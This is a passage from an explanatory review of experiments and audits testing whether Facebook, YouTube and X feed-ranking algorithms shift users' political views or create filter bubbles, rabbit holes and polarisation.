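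Measurements on individuals can miss effects that appear across a whole debate. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses past retweets to simulate a switch from a ranked feed to a chronological one, and finds that the debate as a whole becomes less segregated. However, less segregation in a simulated network is not the same as milder beliefs.

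Clementson's argument explains how a platform could harm public debate even if three months of a different feed changed nobody's mind, but it does not establish that Facebook's ranking did so. To test the argument, researchers would have to change the ranking for whole communities, including the people who post, and track what they write and what their readers come to believe. Facebook's 2018 ranking change was that broad, but it was not randomised.

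### How researchers read the results in 2026

In 2023 Guess said the findings gave "limited evidence" that changes to feeds affected attitudes and behaviour away from the platform. Clementson now considers them alongside a later experiment on X that did find some shift in opinions, and concludes that the effects of ranking vary between platforms, populations and times. On this reading, the 2020 experiments are good evidence that a moderate, temporary change to established users' feeds had little effect on their attitudes, but they don't establish the effects of recommender systems in general.

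In a later paper from the project, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) again found no effects on attitudes in a field experiment lasting several months. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports their finding that untrustworthy sources supplied only 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw. For the most exposed 2.5% of users, however, such sources supplied roughly 60% of the political and social content from pages and groups.

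An average can hide a large effect on a small group. If a change of feed moved 2.5% of users by one standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else, the average would move by only 0.025 standard deviations, well within the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out. But 2.5% of Facebook's 231 million American users is almost six million people.

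## YouTube: slanted recommendations and what viewers did with them

In a 2018 *New York Times* article, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube keeps leading people from what they are watching to something more extreme. In her examples, videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". This rabbit-hole claim goes further than the filter-bubble hypothesis, because it holds that recommendations stay on the viewer's side and also get more extreme as the viewer keeps watching.

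Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested both ideas on nearly 9,000 Americans. Their slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little or no measurable effect on their views. Reducing like-minded posts on Facebook in 2020 had a similar result.

### A copy of YouTube with altered recommendations

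Liu and colleagues built a website that looked and worked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about one political issue at a time. They chose gun control because Americans were already sharply divided over it along party lines, and the minimum wage because Americans were less divided over it.

| Experiment | Issue | Began | People recruited | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
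| 1 | Gun control | June 2021 | 2,583 | Slant of the recommendations |
| 2 | Minimum wage | April 2022 | 2,442 | Slant of the recommendations |
| 3 | Minimum wage | April 2022 | 2,826 | Slant of the recommendations |
| 4 | Minimum wage | May 2024 | 1,032 | Whether a fixed series of videos became more extreme |

The recommendations came from YouTube itself. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), the team started with two videos about guns and followed YouTube's recommendations until they had a network of about 78,000 videos. They then kept only short videos that clearly took a side. The recommendations were those YouTube gives an anonymous visitor, so they did not depend on anyone's viewing history.

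In the first three experiments, participants watched a starting video and then picked each next one from a list of four, for a total of up to five videos. They had to watch at least 30 seconds of each. In the balanced condition, every list had two videos from each side. In the slanted condition, which represented a filter bubble, three of the four videos were on the same side as the one the participant had just watched.

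A survey about a week earlier had sorted participants into liberals, moderates and conservatives on the issue. Liberals and conservatives always started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with a liberal or conservative one at random. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes and then answered the survey questions again.

### How far choices followed the recommendations

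The first slanted list was 75% agreeable for both liberals and conservatives, compared with 50% for a balanced list. Each later slanted list favoured the side of the last video chosen, whatever the viewer's own politics, so if a conservative picked a liberal video, the next list was mostly liberal. Someone picking at random from slanted lists would have a 75% chance of an agreeable second video, but only 62.5% for the third, 56% for the fourth and 53% for the fifth. The average across these four choices is 62%, or 12 percentage points more than with balanced lists.

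The slanted recommendations shifted conservatives' choices by 12 percentage points and liberals' choices by 6. Among people who made all four choices, they replaced, on average, about half a video for each conservative and about a quarter of a video for each liberal.

Participants also showed some confirmation bias. With both kinds of list, they watched videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than if they had chosen at random. This may understate their preference, because they had to judge the videos by thumbnail, channel name and view count. In a separate test, people identified a video's side correctly more often than chance, but liberal videos about guns were particularly hard to recognise.

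Slanted lists sometimes affected how long people watched. In the third experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer when their lists were slanted. In the first experiment, slanted lists led moderates who started with a conservative video to watch for 4.9 minutes less. Liu and colleagues suggest that these moderates were still somewhat liberal and disliked getting more conservative videos. If so, a recommender designed to maximise watch time might avoid showing them such videos.

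### What happened to attitudes

The surveys measured attitudes on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The smallest effect that the first three experiments could reliably detect ranged from 0.02 to 0.04. By a rough calculation, their margins of error were at most about 0.03 in either direction.

Most of the estimated effects of slanted recommendations on attitudes were statistically indistinguishable from zero. For conservatives in the gun experiment, for example, the 95% confidence interval extended no higher than 0.04, an effect that would mean 16% of people moved one step to the right on every five-point question. Slanted recommendations also had no consistent effect on affective polarisation or trust in the media.

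There were two exceptions, both in the third experiment:

- **Conservatives** ended up 0.03 more conservative with slanted lists than with balanced ones.
- **Moderates who started with a conservative video** ended up 0.05 more conservative.

One survey question asked what the federal minimum wage should be, from $0 to $25. A shift of 0.03 on that question would be 75 cents. The first exception fits the filter-bubble hypothesis, since conservatives moved further towards their own end of the scale. The second may not be a move towards an extreme, because if these moderates leaned liberal to begin with, moving to the right could have brought them closer to the middle. Neither effect appeared in the second experiment, which covered the same issue, so the exceptions are weak evidence of a general pattern.

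*Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a summary from the University of Pennsylvania's CSSLab, where some of the researchers work, mentions the conservatives' shift. It also calls the effects on viewing behaviour limited, which is misleading because the slanted lists clearly changed people's choices.

### Could the experiments have found an effect?

Liu and colleagues argue that their experiments could have detected an effect of slanted recommendations, because they detected an effect of the starting video. With slanted recommendations, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. Some of these differences were two or three times the smallest effect of slanted recommendations that the experiments could reliably detect.

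However, the starting video made a much larger difference to what people saw than the slant of the lists did. Someone who chooses at random from slanted lists watches about 3.5 conservative videos out of five after starting with a conservative video, and about 1.5 after starting with a liberal one. That is a difference of nearly two videos, whereas switching from balanced to slanted lists changes the number by only about half a video.

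If attitudes move in proportion to the number of videos, slanted lists should have about a quarter of the starting video's effect. That is only half to three-quarters of the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large immediate effect, but they could easily have missed one this small.

A small effect could still matter if it built up over many sessions, though the three-month experiment on Facebook is some evidence against such a build-up. Liu and colleagues also describe a longer experiment with over 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

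Twenty-three minutes is a long time by the standards of laboratory research. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of experiments in the journal that published their study and found that participants typically spent 101 seconds with the material. In some experiments, videos of about a minute have changed attitudes to immigration and welfare. But participants in those experiments had to watch a particular message, whereas people who can choose may avoid the videos most likely to change their minds.

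### Building a rabbit hole

Liu and colleagues analysed the transcripts of videos that YouTube recommended and found that extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones, not down a rabbit hole of increasingly extreme ones. One would expect this if the recommendations were only loosely related to how extreme the current video is, because most other videos are less extreme.

They therefore had to build a rabbit hole themselves for the fourth experiment. Participants watched a fixed series of minimum-wage videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Liberals and conservatives saw videos from their own side, and moderates were randomly assigned to a liberal or a conservative series. Participants could not choose the next video, much as with YouTube's autoplay.

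The increasingly extreme series had no detectable effect on any group compared with the constant one. But this experiment was less than half the size of the others, so it was less likely to detect a small difference. Moderates did respond to which side the videos were on, as they had in the earlier experiments. Almost 90% of participants said they had learned something, whichever series they watched.

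Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects over months or years, or in a small group of susceptible people. Their findings also apply only to guns and the minimum wage, and opinions on less familiar subjects may be easier to change. Even so, Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has shifted to those who claim that algorithms polarise people. This is reasonable for the claim that YouTube quickly radicalises many ordinary viewers, but less so for claims about slow effects, which the experiments were not designed to test.

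### Automated viewers that follow every recommendation

Researchers often study YouTube's recommendations with sock puppets, automated browsers that watch videos as a person might and record what is recommended. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues used 100,000 of them in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). Each puppet watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each, all from one of five political categories ranging from very left to very right. It then visited the YouTube homepage, opened a video and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times.

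To place a video on the political scale, the team looked at who had tweeted it. They counted how many well-known liberal accounts (L) and conservative accounts (R) those people followed on Twitter, and calculated

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

A video whose sharers followed 10 liberal and 40 conservative accounts would score 0.6, which is just enough to count as very right.

The homepage favoured agreeable videos. For sock puppets trained on very right videos, the top recommendation was also very right 65.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% for those trained on centrist videos. The two groups differed only in what they had watched. For very left sock puppets, the top recommendation was very left 58% of the time and came from the other side 16% of the time.

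Following the "up next" videos did not lead steadily to more extreme content. For very right sock puppets, the share of very right videos after one step was 70% higher than at the start, but after 20 steps it was only 37% higher. On the left, the share changed little. The like-minded videos became very slightly more extreme, from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left, on a scale from −1 to 1.

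Haroon and colleagues found more cause for concern when they checked the recommendations against lists of conspiracy, white nationalist and other problematic channels. These channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. Although the share stayed small, 36% of the sock puppets, including many that had watched only moderate videos, received at least one of these recommendations.

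The preprint, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), concluded that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". The journal version reports no meaningful increase in ideological extremity, which better fits such small changes. The preprint, published in March 2022, describes the same 9.9 million training views, so that part of the data is at least that old.

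Other sock-puppet audits have had different results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one in which 360 bots imitated six kinds of American political viewer and YouTube steered them away from the extremes.

### Automated viewers that copy real people

Someone who watches extreme videos may be following YouTube's recommendations or looking for such videos anyway. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues) separated these two explanations by comparing real viewers with automated copies of them.

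They had the browsing records of a large panel of American desktop users from October 2021 to December 2022, and ran the bots in early 2023. For each of 125 people, most of whom watched far-right videos, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos that the person had watched. At that point YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three followed recommendations instead:

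- One always took the top video in the sidebar.
- One picked a sidebar video at random.
- One picked a homepage video at random.

The researchers gave each video a partisanship score based on its channel and calculated

viewer's preference = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

Suppose the person's next 60 videos average 0.12 and the recommended ones average 0.05. The difference of 0.07 measures the person's preference for more partisan videos than YouTube would have supplied. If the recommended videos had averaged 0.15 instead, the difference would be −0.03, and the recommender would have been pushing the person toward more partisan videos.

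After adjusting for what people had watched in the first 60 videos, Hosseinmardi and colleagues estimated a positive difference for all three rules: 0.029 for the top sidebar video (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.032), 0.016 for a random sidebar video (0.013 to 0.019) and 0.047 for the homepage (0.045 to 0.050). The difference was larger for people who had watched more far-right videos, and it did not change as the bots watched more. On average, someone who let YouTube choose would have seen less partisan videos than these people did, and there was no sign that following recommendations led to increasingly extreme videos.

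The team also tested how quickly recommendations adjust when a person's taste changes. Bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist viewer's history. Within roughly 30 more videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like those of someone who had never watched far-right content. The homepage adjusted more slowly, and a few far-right videos were still there after 90. When the bots had watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the sidebar adjusted just as fast, but the homepage took longer.

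This matters for the feedback loop because if someone becomes more moderate and watches different videos, the sidebar's recommendations soon change to match. But the bots changed their viewing completely, whereas a real person might keep clicking on the far-right videos that remained on the homepage.

### Why the two audits give different pictures

The results are compatible because the two teams compared the recommendations with different baselines. For example, a platform where 5% of the videos are far-right might recommend 40% far-right videos to a viewer who would otherwise choose 70%. This recommender strongly favours agreeable videos compared with the supply, but it has a moderating effect compared with the viewer's own choices.

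Haroon and colleagues compared recommendations to sock puppets with different viewing histories, so their results show how strongly recommendations depend on what someone has watched. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with what the same person went on to watch. Only the second method can show whether the recommender makes someone's viewing more partisan than it would otherwise be, but it can miss a strong bias toward agreeable items if the viewer's own choices are even more one-sided.

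The viewers also differed, since Haroon's sock puppets had watched only videos from one political category and then accepted every recommendation. Few people do either. Among the real viewing histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues sampled, only 1.1% belonged to the mostly far-right group, while 66% were almost entirely centrist. The sock puppets show where YouTube's recommendations would lead a viewer who accepts all of them. A bot that copies a real person also reproduces that person's searches, subscriptions and links from other websites.

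However, YouTube had already been making recommendations to the people whose histories were copied, so some of the videos counted as their own choices were probably recommendations they had accepted. If years of recommendations had given someone a taste for partisan videos, the method would count that taste as the viewer's own. Hosseinmardi and colleagues can therefore show what the recommender adds over the next 60 videos, but not how the person came to want partisan videos.

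### Paths to extreme videos on both sides

Carrasco-Farré, Grimaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Social Identity Theory and Algorithmic Bias*, mapped 1.7 million recommendation links between over 300,000 YouTube videos instead of simulating viewers. They then compared the map with randomised versions of it. If links from one kind of video to another are more common in the real map than in the randomised ones, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

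They found that centre-right videos led to extreme right-wing videos more often than expected, as the rabbit-hole claim predicts. Videos at each political extreme also led unusually often to extreme videos from the opposite side. Esade's *Why algorithms may be making political polarization worse than we think*, an article based on an analysis by two of the researchers, argues that this second pattern may be more dangerous, because people see their opponents at their worst.

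That depends on how often such videos repel viewers, and the Dutch experiments by Keijzer and colleagues found only weak signs that they do. The network study cannot settle the question, because a link shows that a path exists but not how many people take it or what they think afterwards. It also cannot easily separate the effects of the platform's design from those of its users' habits, since recommendations partly reflect what earlier viewers watched. The published abstract gives no date for the data.

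Extreme videos can also be prominent before YouTube has any data on the viewer. The French audit *From institutional journalism to political extremes* covered over 12,000 viewing sessions between January and April 2022. Nearly all the politicians whose videos YouTube recommended belonged to the far left or the far right, even at the first step. Watching more videos sustained the pattern but did little to strengthen it. The audit did not measure how many videos each party had posted, so the far left and far right may simply have been the most active on YouTube.

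### Changes to YouTube since 2018

None of the dated audits covers the system Tufekci criticised. In 2019 YouTube changed its recommendations, and it claimed that this cut the watch time of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can recreate the earlier version to check whether it had the effects critics described.

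*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020) analysed viewing records from January 2016 to December 2019 and found that far-right videos made up only a small part of what people watched. This makes mass radicalisation less plausible, but the records don't include what YouTube recommended.

The most recent of the audits that report their dates ended in early 2023, so the results may not describe the recommender people use in 2026. To track such changes, Haroon and colleagues set up a website that automatically publishes the daily recommendations for left-wing, moderate and right-wing sock puppets. Liu and colleagues' experiments depend less on the version of YouTube because the researchers set the slant of the recommendations themselves.

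## X in 2023: switching the feed algorithm on and off

In the experiments on Facebook and YouTube, changing the recommendations left political opinions almost unchanged. But in an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks ended up with slightly more conservative opinions than people who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching in the other direction made no measurable difference. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) attributes this asymmetry partly to the accounts that people begin to follow while the algorithm is on.

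### Two experiments in one

In 2023 X offered a chronological feed in its Following tab and an algorithmic one in its For You tab. Anyone could switch between the two, so the researchers didn't need X's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed each person already used, and randomly assigned everyone to one of the two. Participants earned $2.50 for using the assigned feed and completing a second survey, and 4,965 of them did the survey.

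Some participants had been using the chronological feed and others the algorithmic feed, so the random assignment produced two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithmic feed and 626 did not. Comparing these two groups shows the effect of switching the algorithm on. The other 3,759 people had been using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default. About half of them switched to the chronological feed, and comparing them with the rest shows the effect of switching the algorithm off.

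Some participants did not use the feed they were assigned. In the survey, 85% said they had used it always or most of the time. Among those who installed a browser extension that recorded their setting, the figure was 89%. For their main estimates, Gauthier and colleagues used an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone by assigned feed, whether or not they used it. This avoids the bias that could come from excluding people who didn't use their assigned feed. For example, if people who disliked conservative posts gave up on the algorithmic feed, leaving them out would make the remaining group look more conservative even if the feed had changed nobody's mind.

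Intention-to-treat estimates understate the effect of using the feed, because some people don't use the one they were assigned. If 85% of each group complied and everyone else used the other feed, then 85% of one group and 15% of the other used the algorithm, a difference of 70 percentage points. An estimate of 0.12 standard deviations would then mean an effect of about 0.17 on people who changed feeds. Gauthier and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who complied directly, and describe the results as very similar.

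### What changed, and in which direction

The table shows the main results in percentages and percentage points. The differences come from unrounded figures.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Effect of switching on (95% interval) | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
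| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. The score in the second row is an average of how much people prioritised issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It appears to move in steps of a third of the scale, so a rise of 4.7 points would result if about one person in seven swapped one of their three priorities for a Republican one.

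Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. In Dolan (2026), *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, calls effects of this size small by the usual conventions. But she points out that they appeared after only seven weeks, and people have used such feeds for years.

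Switching the algorithm off moved the index by 0.02, also in the conservative direction. If switching it off had undone the effect of switching it on, the figure would have been about −0.12. Judging by the published p-value, the margin of error is less than 0.05, so the data rule out a shift to the left of more than about 0.03. The second experiment was also three times the size of the first, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the asymmetry.

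The raw figures also give a hint about longer exposure. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on held about the same views as those who had used it all along. Among those who had switched, 25% considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 23% of long-standing users. On Zelensky the figure was 41% for both groups, and on policy priorities the figures were 42.5% and 43.3%. This seems closer to Rossi and colleagues' averaging reader, whose opinion settles, than to a reader who keeps adding up arguments for years. It is only a hint, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may already have differed from the others.

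### Follows that outlast the algorithm

To find out what the algorithm promoted, Gauthier and colleagues used the browser extension to collect the first 100 posts each person would see in either feed, and a language model labelled them. Posts in the algorithmic feed had, on average, almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Fewer came from news outlets (11% rather than 27%) and more from political activists (27% rather than 22%). The algorithmic feed also had a larger share of conservative posts (17.1% rather than 14.6%) and a slightly larger share of liberal ones (33.0% rather than 32.0%).

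People who switched the algorithm on also began following more conservative activists, a rise of 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32) compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed. Their following of liberal accounts did not change significantly. This is a little surprising, because the algorithm had raised the share of posts from activists on both sides, from 8.4% to 11.0% for conservatives and from 12.9% to 16.1% for liberals.

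The algorithm also changed people's chronological feeds by influencing which accounts they followed. Among people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) than among those who had never switched.

This feedback loop has lasting effects because a follow keeps bringing in posts until the user cancels it. By contrast, in Hosseinmardi and colleagues' tests on YouTube, the sidebar stopped reflecting a history of far-right videos after about 30 videos of another kind. Someone who turns off X's algorithm after years of use still sees posts from the accounts it helped them find, which would explain why switching off changed so little. The same explanation could apply to the Facebook users who moved to a chronological feed in 2020.

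Gauthier and colleagues find some support for this in experiments where people left Facebook, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed. One in 2018 reduced polarisation. Another in 2020 reduced reported votes for Trump, though the effect missed the threshold its researchers had set in advance. But people who leave a platform also lose everything else on it, so these results could have many explanations.

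The follow mechanism is plausible, but the experiment did not test the whole sequence, because no participant switched the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again. The evidence that people keep following the same accounts comes from other participants, who had used the algorithm before the study and barely changed whom they followed when they turned it off. Widmer therefore calls it a "proposed mechanism", while the summary in the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) presents it as the explanation.

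The effect could also persist because people retain the arguments they have accepted. In Deffuant and colleagues' model, readers keep all such arguments, so their beliefs would stay the same even if they unfollowed everyone. To separate the two explanations, researchers could switch the algorithm on and then off again for a group of users, and undo the new follows for a random half of them.

### One side moves, or both move apart

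A feed that favours agreeable items should push liberals to the left and conservatives to the right. If X's algorithm had moved everyone to the right by the same amount, it would have made only conservatives more extreme and left the distance between the two sides unchanged. Either side could have moved more to produce the average effect of 0.12, so we cannot tell from that average whether beliefs became more extreme.

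Gauthier and colleagues therefore split the results by party, though they stress that the sample is too small to test such differences reliably. Democrats' views hardly changed, and Republicans and independents accounted for the effect. If the pattern is real, the two groups moved apart, which is belief polarisation even if only one side moved. Republicans and independents made up 54% of the sample, so if Democrats didn't move at all, an average shift of 0.12 means the other group shifted by about 0.23, and the gap between the groups grew by the same amount.

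Agreeable-item bias does not explain this pattern well. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for both groups:

| Conservative share of political posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Republicans and independents | 52.4% | 54.2% |

For Democrats, this is the opposite of a bias toward agreeable items, though the political posts they saw remained overwhelmingly non-conservative. The bias did appear in posts by activists. In each group's feeds, the algorithm gave a bigger boost to activists from that group's own side. But Republicans and independents were the ones whose views shifted, even though the overall political mix of their feeds changed less than it did for Democrats.

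Confirmation bias could account for this. With the strength of bias that Banisch and Shamon estimated, ten new conservative arguments would move a reader who already leans conservative (a belief balance of +2) by about 7.3, but one who leans equally far the other way by only 2.7. Gauthier and colleagues similarly describe Republicans and independents as more receptive to conservative messages. On this account, the platform favours conservative content equally for everyone, and users' own biases widen the gap between their beliefs.

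The results on the Trump investigations suggest the same. Participants could say that the investigations were contrary to the rule of law, undermined democracy, were an attempt to stop his campaign or were an attack on people like themselves. The effect was larger for views that fewer people in the control group held, so Gauthier and colleagues infer that it was concentrated among Trump's more loyal supporters. If they are right, this is a clear case of people with a firm position becoming firmer. However, they inferred this from the answers and did not compare groups defined by loyalty beforehand.

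The question about the investigations was also better at detecting movement on one side. Very few Democrats considered the investigations unacceptable to begin with, so their answers could hardly have changed if the feed had made them more enthusiastic. The researchers asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only in the second survey. Random assignment makes it fair to compare the groups' averages, but without earlier answers nobody can tell which individuals moved, or whether an independent who ended up further right had started on the left and become more moderate.

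#### Party loyalty and hostility

Switching the algorithm on or off did not affect partisanship or affective polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues combined the two in one measure, and the estimated effect of switching the algorithm on was −0.004 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.04. They suggest that party loyalty and feelings towards the other party are too rigid to change in a few weeks. In Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, the media researcher Judith Möller considers this typical, because media usually have more influence on which issues people find important than on their values or party identity.

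The measure covers only 3,337 participants, roughly the number who identified with one of the two parties, and 68% of them were Democrats. If Democrats were the group whose opinions did not respond to the feed, this sample was less likely to show a change in feelings. The result still makes a large average effect on hostility very unlikely, but it gives little information about Republicans and even less about independents.

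### The smaller group

The whole effect of the algorithm comes from the quarter of participants who had started on the chronological feed. They had deliberately changed X's default setting, and they were slightly older than the others and more likely to be white, to have a degree and to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to resemble each other and got similar results, so these differences do not explain the asymmetry. But Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the groups may also differ in ways nobody measured, such as personality. People who like to control what they see might react more strongly when they lose that control.

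Many of these people had probably used the algorithmic feed before, because it was the default, so switching it on was not necessarily their first exposure to it. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, adds that the study provides no evidence about people who are new to X.

The result depends heavily on splitting participants by their previous feed. Before the experiment, Hodler (2023) registered a comparison between two groups, one on each feed, in *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*. The public part of the registration does not mention participants' previous setting. If that setting is ignored, the published estimates imply a difference of only about 0.02 standard deviations between everyone assigned to the algorithm and everyone assigned to the chronological feed, well within the margin of error. The difference falls from 0.12 mostly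 because the people who responded to the algorithm are only a quarter of the sample, which alone brings the average down to about 0.03. A small difference in the opposite direction among the other three quarters accounts for the rest.

Splitting the sample is still the right choice for this question, because switching the algorithm on and switching it off are different treatments. Part of the registration is not public and may have mentioned the split. But Widmer told Dolan that the team had not expected such a one-directional result, and an unexpected finding in a group of 1,206 people needs a second experiment before anyone can rely on its size. The evidence on follows is weaker still, because it includes only 556 people who started on the chronological feed. The figures on later feed content come from 599 people across both starting groups.

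Möller also noticed that people who had to switch feeds dropped out more often (22.7% against 20.9%), perhaps because switching was inconvenient. This small difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Gauthier and colleagues recalculated the effects under extreme assumptions about who had left and concluded that dropouts did not explain the results.

### A feed from 2023

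The direction of the effect may be specific to the time and place of the experiment, which began more than six months after Elon Musk bought the platform and ended about ten months before he endorsed Trump. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the algorithm promotes whatever is engaging, which in this case happened to be conservative content, and that it could favour other views elsewhere. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), an analysis of feeds from February 2023, similarly links the greater visibility of right-leaning accounts to agitating posts and Musk's attention rather than to their politics as such.

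The feed's tilt towards right-leaning posts seems to have lasted until at least late 2024. Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 automated accounts on X that November for *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), and found that the For You feed amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. Automated accounts have no opinions to change, so this confirms only the tilt and not any effect on beliefs.

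Pixel Envy's blog post *The Political Effects of Twitter’s Feed Algorithm* objects that the paper's title implies the study describes the effects of X's algorithm today, which an experiment from 2023 cannot do. X has changed a lot since then. In January 2026, according to PPC Land, it released the code of a rebuilt For You feed that relies on a model based on Grok, its parent company's AI system, instead of hand-written features. *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July the feed began to favour posts from people who follow each other. Political activists with large audiences rarely follow ordinary users back, so this change might weaken the mechanism that Gauthier and colleagues describe.

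The comparison feed has changed as well. Social Media Today reports that Grok now ranks the Following tab by default, although users can still choose chronological order. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to make sure the control group used chronological order, because otherwise both groups would be using a ranked feed.

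## Whether X's ranking favours posts that users agree with

Some evidence from X contradicts the first step of the filter-bubble hypothesis, which is that platforms show users a larger share of agreeable posts than the available posts contain. In one study, X's ranking tended to promote posts that expressed values users did not share. In another, it promoted angry and partisan posts, and users wanted the political posts it chose less than those in a chronological feed. A likely reason is that people reply to posts they dislike, and X has given heavy weight to the likelihood of a reply when ranking posts.

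### Comparing posts with people's values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a questionnaire about psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and dominance, and installed a browser extension that collected their For You and Following feeds. A language model trained on human ratings then scored how strongly each post expressed each value.

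Epstein and colleagues looked only at posts from accounts the user followed, and estimated whether expressing a value made a post more likely to appear in For You. They used these estimates to rank the values from most promoted to most demoted, then compared that ranking with each user's own priorities using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For example, if a user ranks four values in the order caring, tolerance, tradition and power, and the feed promotes them in the order tradition, power, caring and tolerance, the correlation is −0.6.

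| Average correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values the ranking promoted (repeat study) | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Values in posts they reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

Across all participants, the correlation between their own values and those the ranking promoted was −0.15 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to −0.13). The correlation between their values and those in all the posts from accounts they followed was +0.30, with no difference between the parties. People therefore follow accounts that broadly share their values, but the ranking slightly favours posts that express different ones. Participants partly noticed this. Democrats thought the algorithm matched their values less well than Republicans thought it matched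 theirs, but both groups overestimated the match.

If users tend to agree with posts that share their values, X's ranking shows them a smaller share of agreeable posts than the accounts they follow produce, though the feed can still be mostly agreeable. These results also exclude posts from accounts users don't follow, which make up part of every For You feed.

The values that X promoted most were rule-following, security and tradition, which Schwartz groups under the name "conservation". Posts about preserving nature, which fall outside this group, were slightly demoted. Posts that expressed caring or dependability were also less likely to appear. The estimates seem to come from a single analysis of everyone's posts, so they describe what X promoted in general. Democrats' lower figure may therefore mean only that the promoted values suit Republicans better, not that X chose posts each Democrat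 would disagree with.

Values also measure agreement only indirectly. A flood warning reflects a concern for security but no political position, and people on both sides of a debate about refugees may appeal to caring. The study is therefore better evidence that X's ranking doesn't serve users' stated priorities than that it shows them opinions they reject.

### How a likely reply can lift a disliked post

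In the study, likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched people's values, and only replies did not. These correlations do not support the summary in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), which says the study found that users engage more with content they disagree with.

Replies were 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but in the ranking formula that X published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. If X's predictions had matched what people did, replies would have supplied between half and two-thirds of the combined score from likes, reposts and replies under that formula.

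Suppose the model predicts that a user has a 30% chance of liking a post she agrees with and a 1% chance of replying to it. For a post that annoys her, it predicts a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If we count only these two actions, and a like has a weight of 0.5, the scores are:

| Weight of a reply | Post she likes | Post she dislikes |
|---|---|---|
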